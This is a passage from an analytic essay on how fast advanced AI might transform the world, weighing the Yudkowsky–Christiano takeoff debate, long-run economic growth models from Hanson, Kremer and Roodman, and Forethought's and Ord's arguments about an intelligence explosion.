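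Yudkowsky uses two results from population genetics to answer a possible objection, that later improvements were much harder and that natural selection acted on the brain far more strongly to produce them. If a mutation gives its bearers a fraction *s* more offspring than average, its chance of spreading to the whole population is about 2*s*, and the spread takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. The table uses a population of 100,000 and 25-year generations.

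| Advantage *s* | Chance of spreading | Time to spread |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | about 19,000 years |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | about 190,000 years |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | about 1.9 million years |

Many mutations can spread at once, but selection can't favour one that is useful only alongside another until the other is common. In five million years, about 260 mutations could spread one after another if each gave a 3 per cent reproductive advantage, but fewer than three could if each gave 0.03 per cent. If each improvement had been worth a tenth of the one before, the evolution of the brain would have almost stopped.

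The argument's weak point is that *s* measures success against other members of the species. Yudkowsky mentions sexual selection as a case where being slightly cleverer than one's rivals could bring a disproportionate reward. The problem may be larger than he allows, since people also compete for allies and status, where a small advantage can matter a great deal. The mutations could then have kept spreading even if each added less than the last to what people could do with the physical world.

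We also can't infer the power of a single brain from what its species has achieved. Humans have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, but humans are also far more numerous and can talk. Yudkowsky says that the more we credit writing for nuclear weapons, the less we can credit better brains. If the decisive change was the ability to pass on and accumulate knowledge, that may be a gain a species makes only once. Yudkowsky replies that we may have barely crossed that threshold, since people can't transfer complete skills to each other. He also asks why the printing press brought such large returns if speech had already completed the important step.

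### Christiano's reply

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known answer in a 2018 blog post on "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to transforming the world. He expects takeoff to be fairly gradual, and predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The jump from apes to humans looks like a counterexample, because a small change in brains led to an enormous change in abilities.

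In Christiano's explanation, a chimpanzee gains little from being good at technology, science or accumulating culture, so natural selection was not favouring those abilities. Simple changes that would have greatly improved them could therefore remain unused for millions of years. Once the abilities began to affect survival, the changes spread quickly through selection. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), in which the researcher Richard Ngo named this the "changing selection pressures argument", quotes the central passage.

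A farmer who breeds dogs for their coats might find one day that a litter is superb at herding. If the farmer had bred for herding all along, the dogs would have improved a little each generation. Christiano thinks AI developers are like a farmer who breeds for herding. They select for usefulness throughout, so usefulness should rise without a comparable jump.

One reader of *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* objected in a comment that such changes must have existed, or there would be no humans. The related question for AI is whether developers could overlook changes that are both simple and powerful. Christiano's argument depends on developers finding most of these changes early, while the effects are still small. They may not, because they work under deadlines and often copy what already sells.

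In a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky agrees that evolution was not selecting for nuclear engineering and thinks this makes the case more striking. Our ancestors became better at chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same brains turned out to be able to build a nuclear plant. He reasons that since natural selection adds a few genes at a time, a fairly small change to an ape's brain must be enough to make a huge range of tasks possible at once. Developers might come across such a change too, whatever they were selecting for.

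He also denies that an almost finished design has almost the same effects as a finished one. Chimpanzees have perhaps 95 per cent of our brain technology, he says, but nowhere near 10 per cent of our impact. He thinks Christiano notices that evolution differs from engineering, then falls back on assuming that progress is smooth, without saying what curve it would follow or why. But he grants that systems trained like GPT-3, an early large language model, progress more smoothly than evolution did, because they learn many shallow patterns from a lot of text.

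Quintin Pope goes further than Christiano in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argues that nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and that humans pulled ahead when culture let them keep more of it. AI training has no such loss to fix, he says, because it stores what a system learns directly in the system. He therefore rejects the argument that AI training could build a faster learner that then outpaces it, as evolution did with the human brain.

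Christiano and Pope show that humans' jump ahead of other apes had causes that may be missing in AI, but AI could still have jumps of its own. Since 2021, language models have become more useful through many successive versions, which is closer to what Christiano expected. The dispute remains unsettled, though, because world output has not yet doubled within four years, as Christiano expects it to, and the sudden change Yudkowsky expects would give little warning.

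### Three hundred thousand years

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, compares the change he expects to the rise of human life on Earth. In a 2008 essay quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity*, he uses that comparison to argue that the change could be fast. He describes a laboratory experiment that succeeds and transforms the world within hours. He reasons that early humans could bring about change orders of magnitude faster than other animals, and that malicious software can spread quickly, as the Slammer worm did in 2003 when it infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet in about ten minutes.

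The worm is evidence of what can happen within minutes or hours, but only when software copies itself across a network that people have already built. The rise of humans took much longer. The oldest fossils that most anthropologists assign to *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old. Farming began some 12,000 years ago and industry about 250 years ago, so our species has spent more than 99.9 per cent of its history without industry. A traveller comparing our ancestors with chimpanzees a quarter of a million years ago would have found that our ancestors used fire and spears while chimpanzees used stripped twigs. Our ancestors had not yet made any buildings that a chimpanzee could mistake for part of nature.

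The first members of our species had longer, lower skulls than ours, and the modern rounded shape became widespread only within the last hundred thousand years or so. Even counting from then, people lived for tens of thousands of years without building a city. The delay was even longer before our species. Handaxes remained a standard tool for more than a million years, with modest refinements, while their makers' brains grew by about half.

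Vinge could say that he meant relative speed. People reached the Arctic by sewing fur clothing, probably within a few tens of thousands of years of leaving Africa, whereas bears probably needed hundreds of thousands of years to become polar bears. On those figures, people were about ten times as fast. A machine ten times as fast as people would cover the 12,000 years from the first farms to industry in 1,200 years, and one a thousand times as fast would take 12 years. We can't work out from apes or bears which ratio to use.

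A machine would also begin with our libraries, laboratories and power stations, which the first humans did not have. That is a good reason to expect a much shorter delay, but it would apply equally to a machine no cleverer than its builders, because it depends on knowledge and equipment that people have accumulated.

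## The acceleration of growth from foraging to industry

Economic historians have estimated how many people lived, and how much they produced, from long before the visitor's time onward. These estimates might help show how much faster a better mind could change the world, for which comparisons with apes and bears do not provide a usable figure. If output grew faster in each era than in the one before, the size of those speed-ups might indicate what another one would bring. The estimates are an attempt to measure the acceleration that Tim Urban's Die Progress Unit conveyed as an impression.

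### Steady growth and accelerating growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it rises by the same percentage every year, so that its doubling time stays the same. Savings at 3.5 per cent interest double about every 20 years, whether the account holds ten dollars or ten million. Growth can also speed up as the quantity gets larger. One formula covers both cases:

growth rate = *s* × *y*ᴮ

Here *y* is the size of the economy, *s* is a constant, and *B* determines how strongly growth depends on size. If *B* is 0, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, an economy that has doubled grows twice as fast, so its next doubling takes half as long. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, the one after that takes 25, and so on, so all the doublings fit into 200 years, just as all of Urban's shrinking units fitted into less than 37. In the equation, the economy becomes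 infinite after 200 years. Any smaller *B* above 0 only postpones that date. If *B* is 0.55, each doubling takes 68 per cent as long as the last, and the whole series lasts about 315 years.

Real economies can't become infinite, so many economists distrust any formula with this property. The growth theorist Robert Solow joked that it was one thing for a quantity to pass every limit eventually and another for it to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Roodman (2020) quotes the joke in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* and describes an early example of such a formula. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population since the birth of Christ and announced, evidently tongue in cheek, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, the growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

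### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson avoids the infinite date by dividing history into growth modes, long periods that each have a roughly steady growth rate. His IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives the simplest version. In about two million years of hunting and gathering, our ancestors increased from roughly 10,000 to 4 million. Their numbers doubled between eight and nine times, or once every nearly quarter of a million years. Farmers, who appeared about 10,000 years ago, doubled their numbers every 900 years. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years.

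Population can stand in for output in the early periods because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, combined population estimates with modern output figures and fitted exponential curves to the 54 data points. In his preferred model, farming displaced foraging quite sharply, which makes sense because the two competed for land and labour. Industry took over gradually, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied tools to farms. On this model, the industrial transition was still under way when Hanson wrote, and industry's own doubling time was 6.3 years, much shorter than the 15 years observed by then.

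Hanson then supposed that the next transition would speed up growth by as much as one of the earlier ones did. Each figure in the last column is 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, divided by a past speed-up.

| Transition | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Speed-up | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains to foraging | 34 million years | 224,000 years | about 150 | 2.1 weeks |
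| Foraging to farming | 224,000 years | 909 years | about 250 | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 909 years | 6.3 years | about 145 | 2.3 weeks |

The three answers agree closely, but they rest on very little evidence. The top row compares the growth of the human economy with something that isn't an economy, the growth of the largest animal brains over 550 million years. Without that row, the forecast is an extrapolation from two cases.

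The estimate also depends on the choice of model. Hanson tried a simpler one that adds four exponential curves together. It fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7, but it splits the industrial transition into two smaller steps. If the next speed-up could be as small as one of those, the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. Hanson gave a range of one month to four years in June 1998, when he announced an early version of the paper in a mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*. The final version, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, gives a doubling time "measured in days", but says that history suggests this only weakly.

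The 6.3-year figure may also be wrong. Under Hanson's preferred model, industry's contribution should have overtaken that of the older economy in about 2020. Growth should then have been halfway between the two modes' rates, at between 5 and 6 per cent a year. But according to Roodman, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of less than 4 per cent a year.

The method is worst at predicting dates. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of output as farming or foraging did, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. Hanson got dates between 2067 and 2120 by counting the doublings differently or by using the data on animal brains. He also tested two models on data up to 1900. The simpler one predicted a 35-fold increase in output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold increase, but his preferred model predicted only a 22-fold increase because it placed the transition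 forty years too late.

In a passage from his 2008 article that Econlib (2008) quotes, Hanson expects a 60- to 250-fold speed-up, after which the economy would double in "a week to a month". Dividing a doubling time of 15 years by those factors instead gives three weeks to three months. His shorter range fits the earlier model's doubling time of 6.3 years much better.

The article opens with a comparison similar to the Stone Age visitor. Our economy would stupefy a Roman merchant as much as Rome's would have confounded a caveman, and Hanson predicts that our grandchildren's economy would amaze us in a similar way. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he admitted that the printed sentence was a bit too bold. In his last draft, he wrote only that the future "might" amaze us.

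### Kremer on population and ideas

Hanson describes the speed-ups without needing to know what caused them. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offers population growth as a cause. More people come up with more improvements, as among Henrich's arrow-makers. Since everyone can use the same invention, twice as many people should improve technology twice as fast.

Kremer adds the old assumption of Thomas Malthus that people have children until they reach the limit of what the land can support. Better technology then leads to more people instead of richer people, and more people produce more ideas. Together the two assumptions give

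growth rate of population = *g* × *p* / (1 − *α*)

where *p* is the population, *g* is how productive the average person is as an inventor, and *α* measures how much additional workers add to the output of a fixed amount of land. Since *g* and *α* are constants, growth is proportional to population. This is the earlier formula with *B* equal to 1, so population reaches infinity at a finite date unless something interrupts the process.

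Kremer's own figures provide a quick test of the rule. If it held exactly, the last column of this table would be the same in every row.

| Year | Population | Growth per year | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | 0.3% |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| 1900 | 1,625 million | 0.83% | 0.5% |
| 1960 | 3,019 million | 2.0% | 0.7% |
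| 1980 | 4,450 million | 1.8% | 0.4% |

The numbers in the last column stay within a factor of four while the population grows a thousandfold, which is impressive for such a simple rule. The rule fails in the bottom row, where a population of 4.45 billion grew by 1.8 per cent a year instead of the roughly 3 per cent expected from the 1960 figures.

Kremer also used a natural experiment from the end of the ice age, when rising seas cut the world into regions that had almost no contact for ten thousand years. The larger regions started with more people, so they should have developed faster. By 1500 the Old World was the most developed, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by area. The odds of getting this order by chance are 1 in 24. On tiny Flinders Island, the last inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after the water cut them off.

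That is suggestive, but four regions are a small sample, and they differed in much besides size, including which plants and animals people could domesticate. The bottom of the ranking also depends on Tasmania, where the archaeology is disputed. Kremer's explanation, like Henrich's, doesn't require any difference in inborn intelligence. In his equation each person's inventiveness stays constant, and growth speeds up only because there are more people.

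### Roodman's fit and the year 2047

David Roodman did this work at Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. He used world output instead of population, starting with $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each. He also built random shocks into the model to account for events like the Black Death, and a shock in one century affects growth in the next.

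When Roodman ran the fitted model repeatedly from 10,000 BC, the results varied widely. In one of the twenty simulations he plotted, output shot up towards infinity by 3000 BC, and in others it had still not done so by AD 5000. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When he started the simulations from output in 2019, the median year for output to reach infinity was 2047, plus or minus 16 years. A revised version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), gives the same median year.

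Roodman acknowledges that the model fits some periods badly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least nine tenths of the paths simulated from earlier data, so the industrial revolution looks like a break from the earlier pattern rather than ordinary variation. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. On a smooth curve with Roodman's estimated exponent of 0.55 that ends in 2047, output would have been growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, nearly twice the actual rate.

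He does not believe the infinite figure either, because innovations take time to spread and any delay makes the figure merely enormous. When his model included natural resources that a growing economy uses up, output exploded and then collapsed. He concludes that an economy whose growth depends on its size is unstable, and that people should take seriously a wider range of futures than steady growth of a few per cent a year, a conclusion that is easier to defend than a predicted date.

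### Morris's index and his forager

The Stanford historian Ian Morris uses a broader measure than output, an index of social development that scores societies on energy use, the size of their largest city, capacity for war and information technology. He said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he designed the index to compare East and West, and only later thought of extending its trends into the future.

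From the ice age to the present, the score rose by about 900 points. If its recent growth continues, it will reach about 5,000 by 2103, when the Eastern line would also catch up with the Western one. Morris himself mocks the precision of that date, but he infers that the next century could bring four times as much change as the previous 15,000 years.

How the coming century compares with the past depends on whether one counts points or doublings. Ice-age foragers score only about 4 points, so the index had to double nearly eight times to reach 900. Going from 900 to 5,000 in the coming century would take two and a half doublings, at a modest 1.7 per cent a year. That would be more than four times as many points as the index has gained since the ice age, but only about a third as many doublings.

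To illustrate such growth, Morris imagines telling a forager that world output will grow thirtyfold. She could understand the number, but foraging could not produce that much, because there would not be enough game or wild plants. Her descendants would have to settle in villages, plough fields and obey kings, and they would catch new diseases. Morris expects an equally deep change if our output grows thirtyfold. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that this takes only a century of growth at 3.5 per cent a year.

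The comparison with the forager is a useful reminder that the future may differ from the present in more than scale, but it is too strong as a forecast, because output has already grown more than thirtyfold in a single century. By the estimates Hanson used, world output grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. Life changed greatly in that time, but someone from 1900 already knew factories, telephones, newspapers and elections. The first thirtyfold increase after 10,000 BC took far longer. If output kept pace with population, Kremer's figures put its completion between 500 and 200 BC.

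Wiblin also asked what would happen if the growth rate tripled, as he thinks it did at least once before. The result is much larger than most people would guess.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Doublings in a century | Size after a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 20 years | 5.0 | 31 times |
| 10.5% | 6.9 years | 14.4 | about 22,000 times |

No period of history resembles the bottom row. Morris thought the basic reasoning fit the historical record, but added that development has also stagnated or fallen for centuries at a time.

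### The quality of the early figures

All these curves depend on estimates for periods when nobody collected data. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel wrote that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also found little sign in newer archaeological data, including estimates based on radiocarbon dates, that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy. Garfinkel agrees that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but he thinks the evidence fits a single jump at least as well as a long acceleration.

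The apparent acceleration in population growth before 1500 could be the result of an error in the estimate for AD 1. On Kremer's figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and about every 1,140 years from then until 1500. If there were 255 million people in AD 1 instead of 170 million, the doubling times become 1,670 years and 2,040 years, which means growth slowed. Paul Christiano, who argued for a gradual AI takeoff, noted in the comments on Garfinkel's essay that the true error could easily be larger than that.

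Christiano still believed in continuous acceleration. He argued that discarding the figure for AD 1 removes one piece of evidence for it, but that growth also accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. He thought a model with three separate growth modes needed more assumptions to fit the same facts. Hanson's version has a plausible explanation for farming, since farmers can multiply until they outnumber foragers, but Christiano had heard no equally convincing explanation for a sudden jump since then.

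In his comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman notes that Garfinkel mostly tests whether *B* is 1, as Kremer's model requires. But a curve with any *B* above 0 accelerates and reaches infinity, so ruling out 1 does not rule out acceleration. Roodman also accepts that growth may have risen in separate jumps, and that all the jumps may already have happened.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reviews this dispute in *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, on his blog Cold Takes. All sides agree that growth since the industrial revolution has been much faster than anything before. Karnofsky says that if this came from a new growth mode, another, faster one might follow. It is reasonable to ask whether one will, but Garfinkel's criticism makes the answer much less certain. With the early figures in doubt, only one acceleration is well documented,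 which is too few to establish a trend.

### Slower growth and smaller families

The best data are also the hardest to reconcile with acceleration. A commenter on the blog post *Hyperbolic growth* notes that the world economy grew by around 6 per cent in 1965 and has doubled three times since, but now grows by about 3.5 per cent a year. With Roodman's exponent, three doublings should have roughly tripled the rate, to about 19 per cent. The commenter considers such a long decline unprecedented and suspects that the fastest growth is already over. Some of today's growth comes from poorer countries catching up, as China did, and this can't continue once they have caught up.

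Kremer's explanation assumes that population growth rises with income only up to a point, and that at high incomes people have fewer children. Technology eventually improved faster than the population could grow, so incomes rose, and then birth rates fell. This breaks the loop between people and ideas, because more output no longer leads to more children and therefore more inventors, though it still pays for better schools and laboratories.

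Ideas may also become harder to find. The economist Charles Jones proposed a version of Kremer's equation in which each improvement makes further improvements harder. In this version, steady technological growth requires a steadily growing number of researchers, and if their number stops rising, technology improves more and more slowly. Tom Davidson, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, concludes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that such models are consistent with growth not having sped up since 1880. In these models, growth would accelerate again if more output once more led to more people.

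### Karnofsky's limit

The economies of rich countries have grown fairly steadily, by a few per cent a year, for more than a century. Karnofsky argues in *The Most Important Century*, a series of posts on Cold Takes, that this can't be normal, because at present rates the galaxy would run out of atoms to support the economy in less than 10,000 years.

Growth of 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years would multiply the economy by 1.02¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁶. The galaxy contains roughly 10⁷⁰ atoms at most, so each atom would have to support ten thousand trillion economies the size of today's. The economy would pass one present-day world economy per atom after about 8,100 years.

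The usual objection is that value can grow without using more matter. A better song uses no more atoms than a worse one, and a future economy might consist largely of such things. This could raise the limit a great deal, but it is hard to believe that people could make a single atom worth more than everything the world now produces.

Karnofsky is probably right, then, that steady growth will be brief compared with the 300,000 years our species has existed. He lists three ways it could end: growth fades away, speeds up sharply, or collapses. We can't infer from the argument which of these to expect, or when. Growth could decline gradually over the next thousand years and never come near the limit.

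### AI workers and the broken loop

Kremer's loop broke because richer people stopped having larger families. A reader of *1960 The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, a post about this break, pointed out that AI systems can copy themselves, so the number of people need no longer limit the number of researchers. If AI systems were about as good at research as people are, more output would pay for more computers, the AI systems running on them would find more ideas, and those ideas would raise output again.

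In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a report for Coefficient Giving, Davidson describes another loop, in which machinery pays for more machinery. At present an additional machine adds less than the last one unless there is another worker to run it. If machines could do the worker's job as well, owners could keep reinvesting their output without this loss. In a simple version of the model, with technology held constant,

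growth rate of machinery = *s* × *K*ᵅ⁻¹

where *K* is the amount of machinery, including AI workers, and *α* here shows how output responds to it. This has the same form as the first formula, with *α* − 1 in place of *B*. If doubling the machinery exactly doubles output, *α* is 1 and growth is exponential. If *α* is slightly smaller, growth slows down, and if it is slightly larger, growth runs off to infinity.

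The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls this a knife edge and objects that forecasts of explosive growth follow trivially from it. The objection is a good one against a model that contains only machinery, but it is weaker when the machines also do research. Suppose that after each 1 per cent improvement in technology, keeping up the same rate of progress takes *k* per cent more researchers, and that the number of AI researchers rises in step with machinery. Growth then accelerates whenever (1 − *α*) × *k* is less than 1. If *α* is 0.9, because land and minerals are scarce, *k* would have to be at least 10 to prevent this. Growth can therefore accelerate under a wider range of conditions than the paper suggests, provided that AI can take over practically all human work, on building sites and in hospitals as well as in offices, because any essential step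 that people still had to carry out would be a bottleneck.

Estimates of what AI will do to growth differ widely, mainly because economists make different assumptions about how much human work it will replace. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 1 per cent in total over ten years. He started from the tasks that AI could be expected to take over profitably in that time and multiplied by the likely savings, so his estimate does not cover machines that replace nearly all workers. Roodman's 2026 paper puts an ordinary growth forecast for this century at 2.5 per cent a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries will finish catching up with richer ones. He contrasts this forecast with his own model, which according to Davidson gives an even chance of growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2043. At 30 per cent, output would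 double every 2.6 years, and the 37-fold increase of the twentieth century would take about 14 years.

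## A century of progress in ten years

Life with a growth rate of 30 per cent a year is hard to picture. In their 2025 paper on the intelligence explosion for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse imagine everything that people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 arriving within one decade. Unlike the Stone Age visitor, the people of 1925 would have to live through the whole period of change.

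### The decade after 1925

Events happen in the same order, but the gaps between them shrink to a tenth of their actual length. The Moon landing moves from 1969 to the middle of 1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in 1926, the Manhattan Project starts that October, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. A child born on New Year's Day 1925 is four when people walk on the Moon and eight when the first iPhone goes on sale.

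If a century of progress took ten years, the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days in 1962, would begin in late 1928 and last 31 hours. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that the administration would probably have chosen a much riskier course if it had had only 24 hours to decide.

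If people sped up along with everything else, the faster pace would make no difference to them. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks whether the inhabitants of a simulated world would feel an explosion if everything around them accelerated uniformly. People outside that world would see the speedup. For a while they could record events and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind and eventually lose track.

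MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine technology speeding up while people stay as they are. They compare this to a century in which technology advances at its historical pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions would struggle too, because many work to fixed timetables. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. Its rules require at least 15 days' public notice for such meetings. In the compressed decade, those 15 days would bring as much new technology as five months do now.

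The thought experiment takes premise 4 for granted, since it assumes that new ideas become rockets and telephones on schedule. The Apollo programme took just over eight years from Kennedy's announcement to the landing and employed some 400,000 people at its peak. The compressed version gives them less than ten months, and most of the engineers would have to learn their profession in about five months. The assumption is harmless in a thought experiment about rushed decisions. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if AI development continues without an agreed slowdown, and they need an argument for that claim.

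### The growth of AI research effort

They compare the growth of human and AI research effort. The world's human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, and by less than 5 per cent on any estimate they use. AI effort grows much faster. When they wrote, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many AI systems of the same quality to work each year as the year before.

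A 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400 per cent, which is 600 times the 4 per cent growth in human effort. Forethought rounds this down to "more than 500x". The gap is smaller when measured by doubling time. On these figures, AI effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort about every eighteen years, so AI effort doubles about 80 times as often.

Such rapid growth in AI research has little effect on the total while AI does very little of the research, but the effect then becomes large suddenly. Suppose people do 100 units of research this year and AI systems do 1. Next year people do 104 and AI systems do 25, so the total rises by 28 per cent. The year after that, people do 108 and AI systems do 625, and the total rises more than fivefold.

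The example assumes that a unit of AI research can replace a unit of human research, which is the hardest part of the argument to establish. If an AI system can't tell which questions are promising, somebody still has to choose the questions, even if there are a million copies of the system. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, and their calculation starts only once AI systems can together do almost all the thinking that research requires. They expect AI to reach that point within two decades, and fairly probably within one. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort then grows fivefold a year and is about ten million times larger after ten years. In their aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year.

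### When ideas get harder to find

Ten times as much research doesn't bring ten times as much progress. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work, and the easier discoveries tend to come first. Forethought describes both effects with a formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = *c* × *S*⁰·⁷⁵ / *A*²·⁴

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and *c* is a constant. The exponent 0.75 allows for duplicated work, and 2.4 measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Both numbers come from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, who assumed the 0.75 and estimated the 2.4 from American data.

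Research effort that grows by 4 per cent a year becomes about 50 times as large over an ordinary century. All of that increase goes into keeping technology growing at 1.25 per cent a year.

To make technology grow ten times as fast from the same starting point, *S*⁰·⁷⁵ has to be ten times as large, so *S* has to be 21.5 times as large. During the compressed decade, ideas also get harder by as much as they would in the whole century, which calls for the same 50-fold increase as before. Multiplying 21.5 by 50 gives about 1,080. A century of progress in ten years therefore takes roughly a thousand times as much research effort by the end of the decade. (Forethought's quick estimate is about 620, because it compounds growth of 40 per cent a year for ten years, which gives 29 instead of 50. Elsewhere the paper also uses a round figure of 1,000.)

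The ten-million-fold increase in the conservative scenario is far more than enough for a century of progress in ten years, and would produce about three centuries' worth. Even if physical delays forced AI systems to do ten times as much thinking for the same result, the required increase would rise only to 10,000-fold.

This large margin depends on the formula holding far outside the range in which anyone has tested it. A footnote in Forethought's paper, which credits the point to the economist Philip Trammell, describes what might happen if researchers run out of tasks they can do in parallel. Extra researchers would then mostly wait for experiments that have to be done in sequence, and progress might rise with the logarithm of research effort instead of a power of it. The table compares the two assumptions. Both give the same result for a small increase in today's effort, and neither column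 accounts for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Increase in research effort | Speed-up with the power formula | Speed-up with the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 1,000-fold | 178 times | 6.2 times |
| 10-million-fold | about 178,000 times | 13 times |

Under the logarithmic assumption, a ten-million-fold increase barely produces the tenfold speed-up, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. According to the footnote, the case for a century of progress in a decade then "no longer seems clear". History provides little evidence for choosing between the columns, because the world's effective number of researchers has grown only roughly twentyfold since 1930, and nobody has seen the effect of a ten-million-fold increase.

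### A tenfold speed-up and a feedback loop

A century of progress in ten years does not require an intelligence explosion in I. J. Good's sense, where machines improve machines ever faster. Forethought's conservative scenario includes no such loop. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) separates the two ideas mathematically.

In a plain tenfold speed-up, AI capability advances each year as far as it would have in ten years with human researchers alone. Ord thinks this alone could be dangerous, because each year would bring a decade's worth of new problems while the people dealing with them worked no faster.

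When growth feeds on itself, the shape of the curve changes. A common model is

rate of improvement = *k* × *A*ʳ

where *A* is now the capability of the AI systems and *k* is a constant. This is Roodman's formula for world output with *r* in place of 1 + *B*, so capability becomes infinite at a finite date if *r* is above 1. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, gave the idea a simple form in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles after two years of work, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on the computers. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the series runs out after four years.

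Ord objects that every loop of this kind takes time to complete. When a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker and the sound starts to howl, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because sound takes that long to cover the distance. He calls the equivalent delay for AI the generation time, which is how long one system takes to produce an improved successor. He proves that capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, no matter how large the gains from each generation are.

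Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no generation can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory has to make the new chips. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and a fifth takes another 3, which brings the total to four years. The computers are then 32 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. After that their speed doubles every three months, or grows 16-fold a year. This growth is still extremely rapid, but it is exponential, so the speed remains finite at every date.

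Ord considers a course like this quite plausible. In it, capability first grows at the pace of human research, then accelerates as AI systems shorten the loop. It settles into a much faster exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally levels off near some limit. Loops differ greatly in length. Rewriting the software around a model can take an AI system seconds, while training a better model takes months and replacing the machines that print today's chips might take decades. The shortest loops probably run out of improvements soonest, because they leave most of the system unchanged.

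Forethought gives roughly even odds that AI systems working on AI software could keep speeding up their own progress for some time. This requires each doubling of research effort to at least double the software's performance. Ord warns that no finite run of measurements can establish whether growth will reach infinity by some date. If monthly growth went from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and continued in the same pattern, capability would still be finite on every date, even though the first few months look like the start of a curve that reaches infinity.

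### Experiments that take time

Kevin Kelly, who doubts that intelligence has a single scale, also doubts that more of it would change the world quickly. His essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, is named for the belief that a mind can solve any problem if it thinks hard enough. He imagines that a machine smarter than any human appears on 12 February 2045, Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says that "not much" would happen the next day.

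Kelly is replying to a scenario in which the machine takes over the internet's spare computing power, works out how proteins fold, and e-mails orders to laboratories, all within hours. Two days later it has the parts for a microscopic machine that can build better ones. Kelly objects that reading every published paper wouldn't reveal how cells age, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Somebody has to do the experiments, which take time because cells grow at their own pace. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. A computer can simulate a cell faster than the real one lives, but researchers have to check the simulation against real cells.

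The protein example now counts partly against his argument. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and Forethought estimates that laboratory methods would have taken 80 years to match what it did in one. But AlphaFold could replace so many experiments because it had learned from structures that laboratories had worked out one at a time over about half a century. It also predicts a protein's shape without fully explaining what the protein does.

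Kelly's argument also supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. He tells readers not to worry about the singularity in their lifetimes, but he shows only that great discoveries would not follow within days. He himself hopes that a superintelligence would speed up discovery significantly. Even if each experiment took months or years, the world could still be transformed after ten years.

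Dario Amodei takes a similar view in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei runs Anthropic, a company that sells AI, so he has a commercial interest in high expectations for it. But he rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, then lists what would hold them back.

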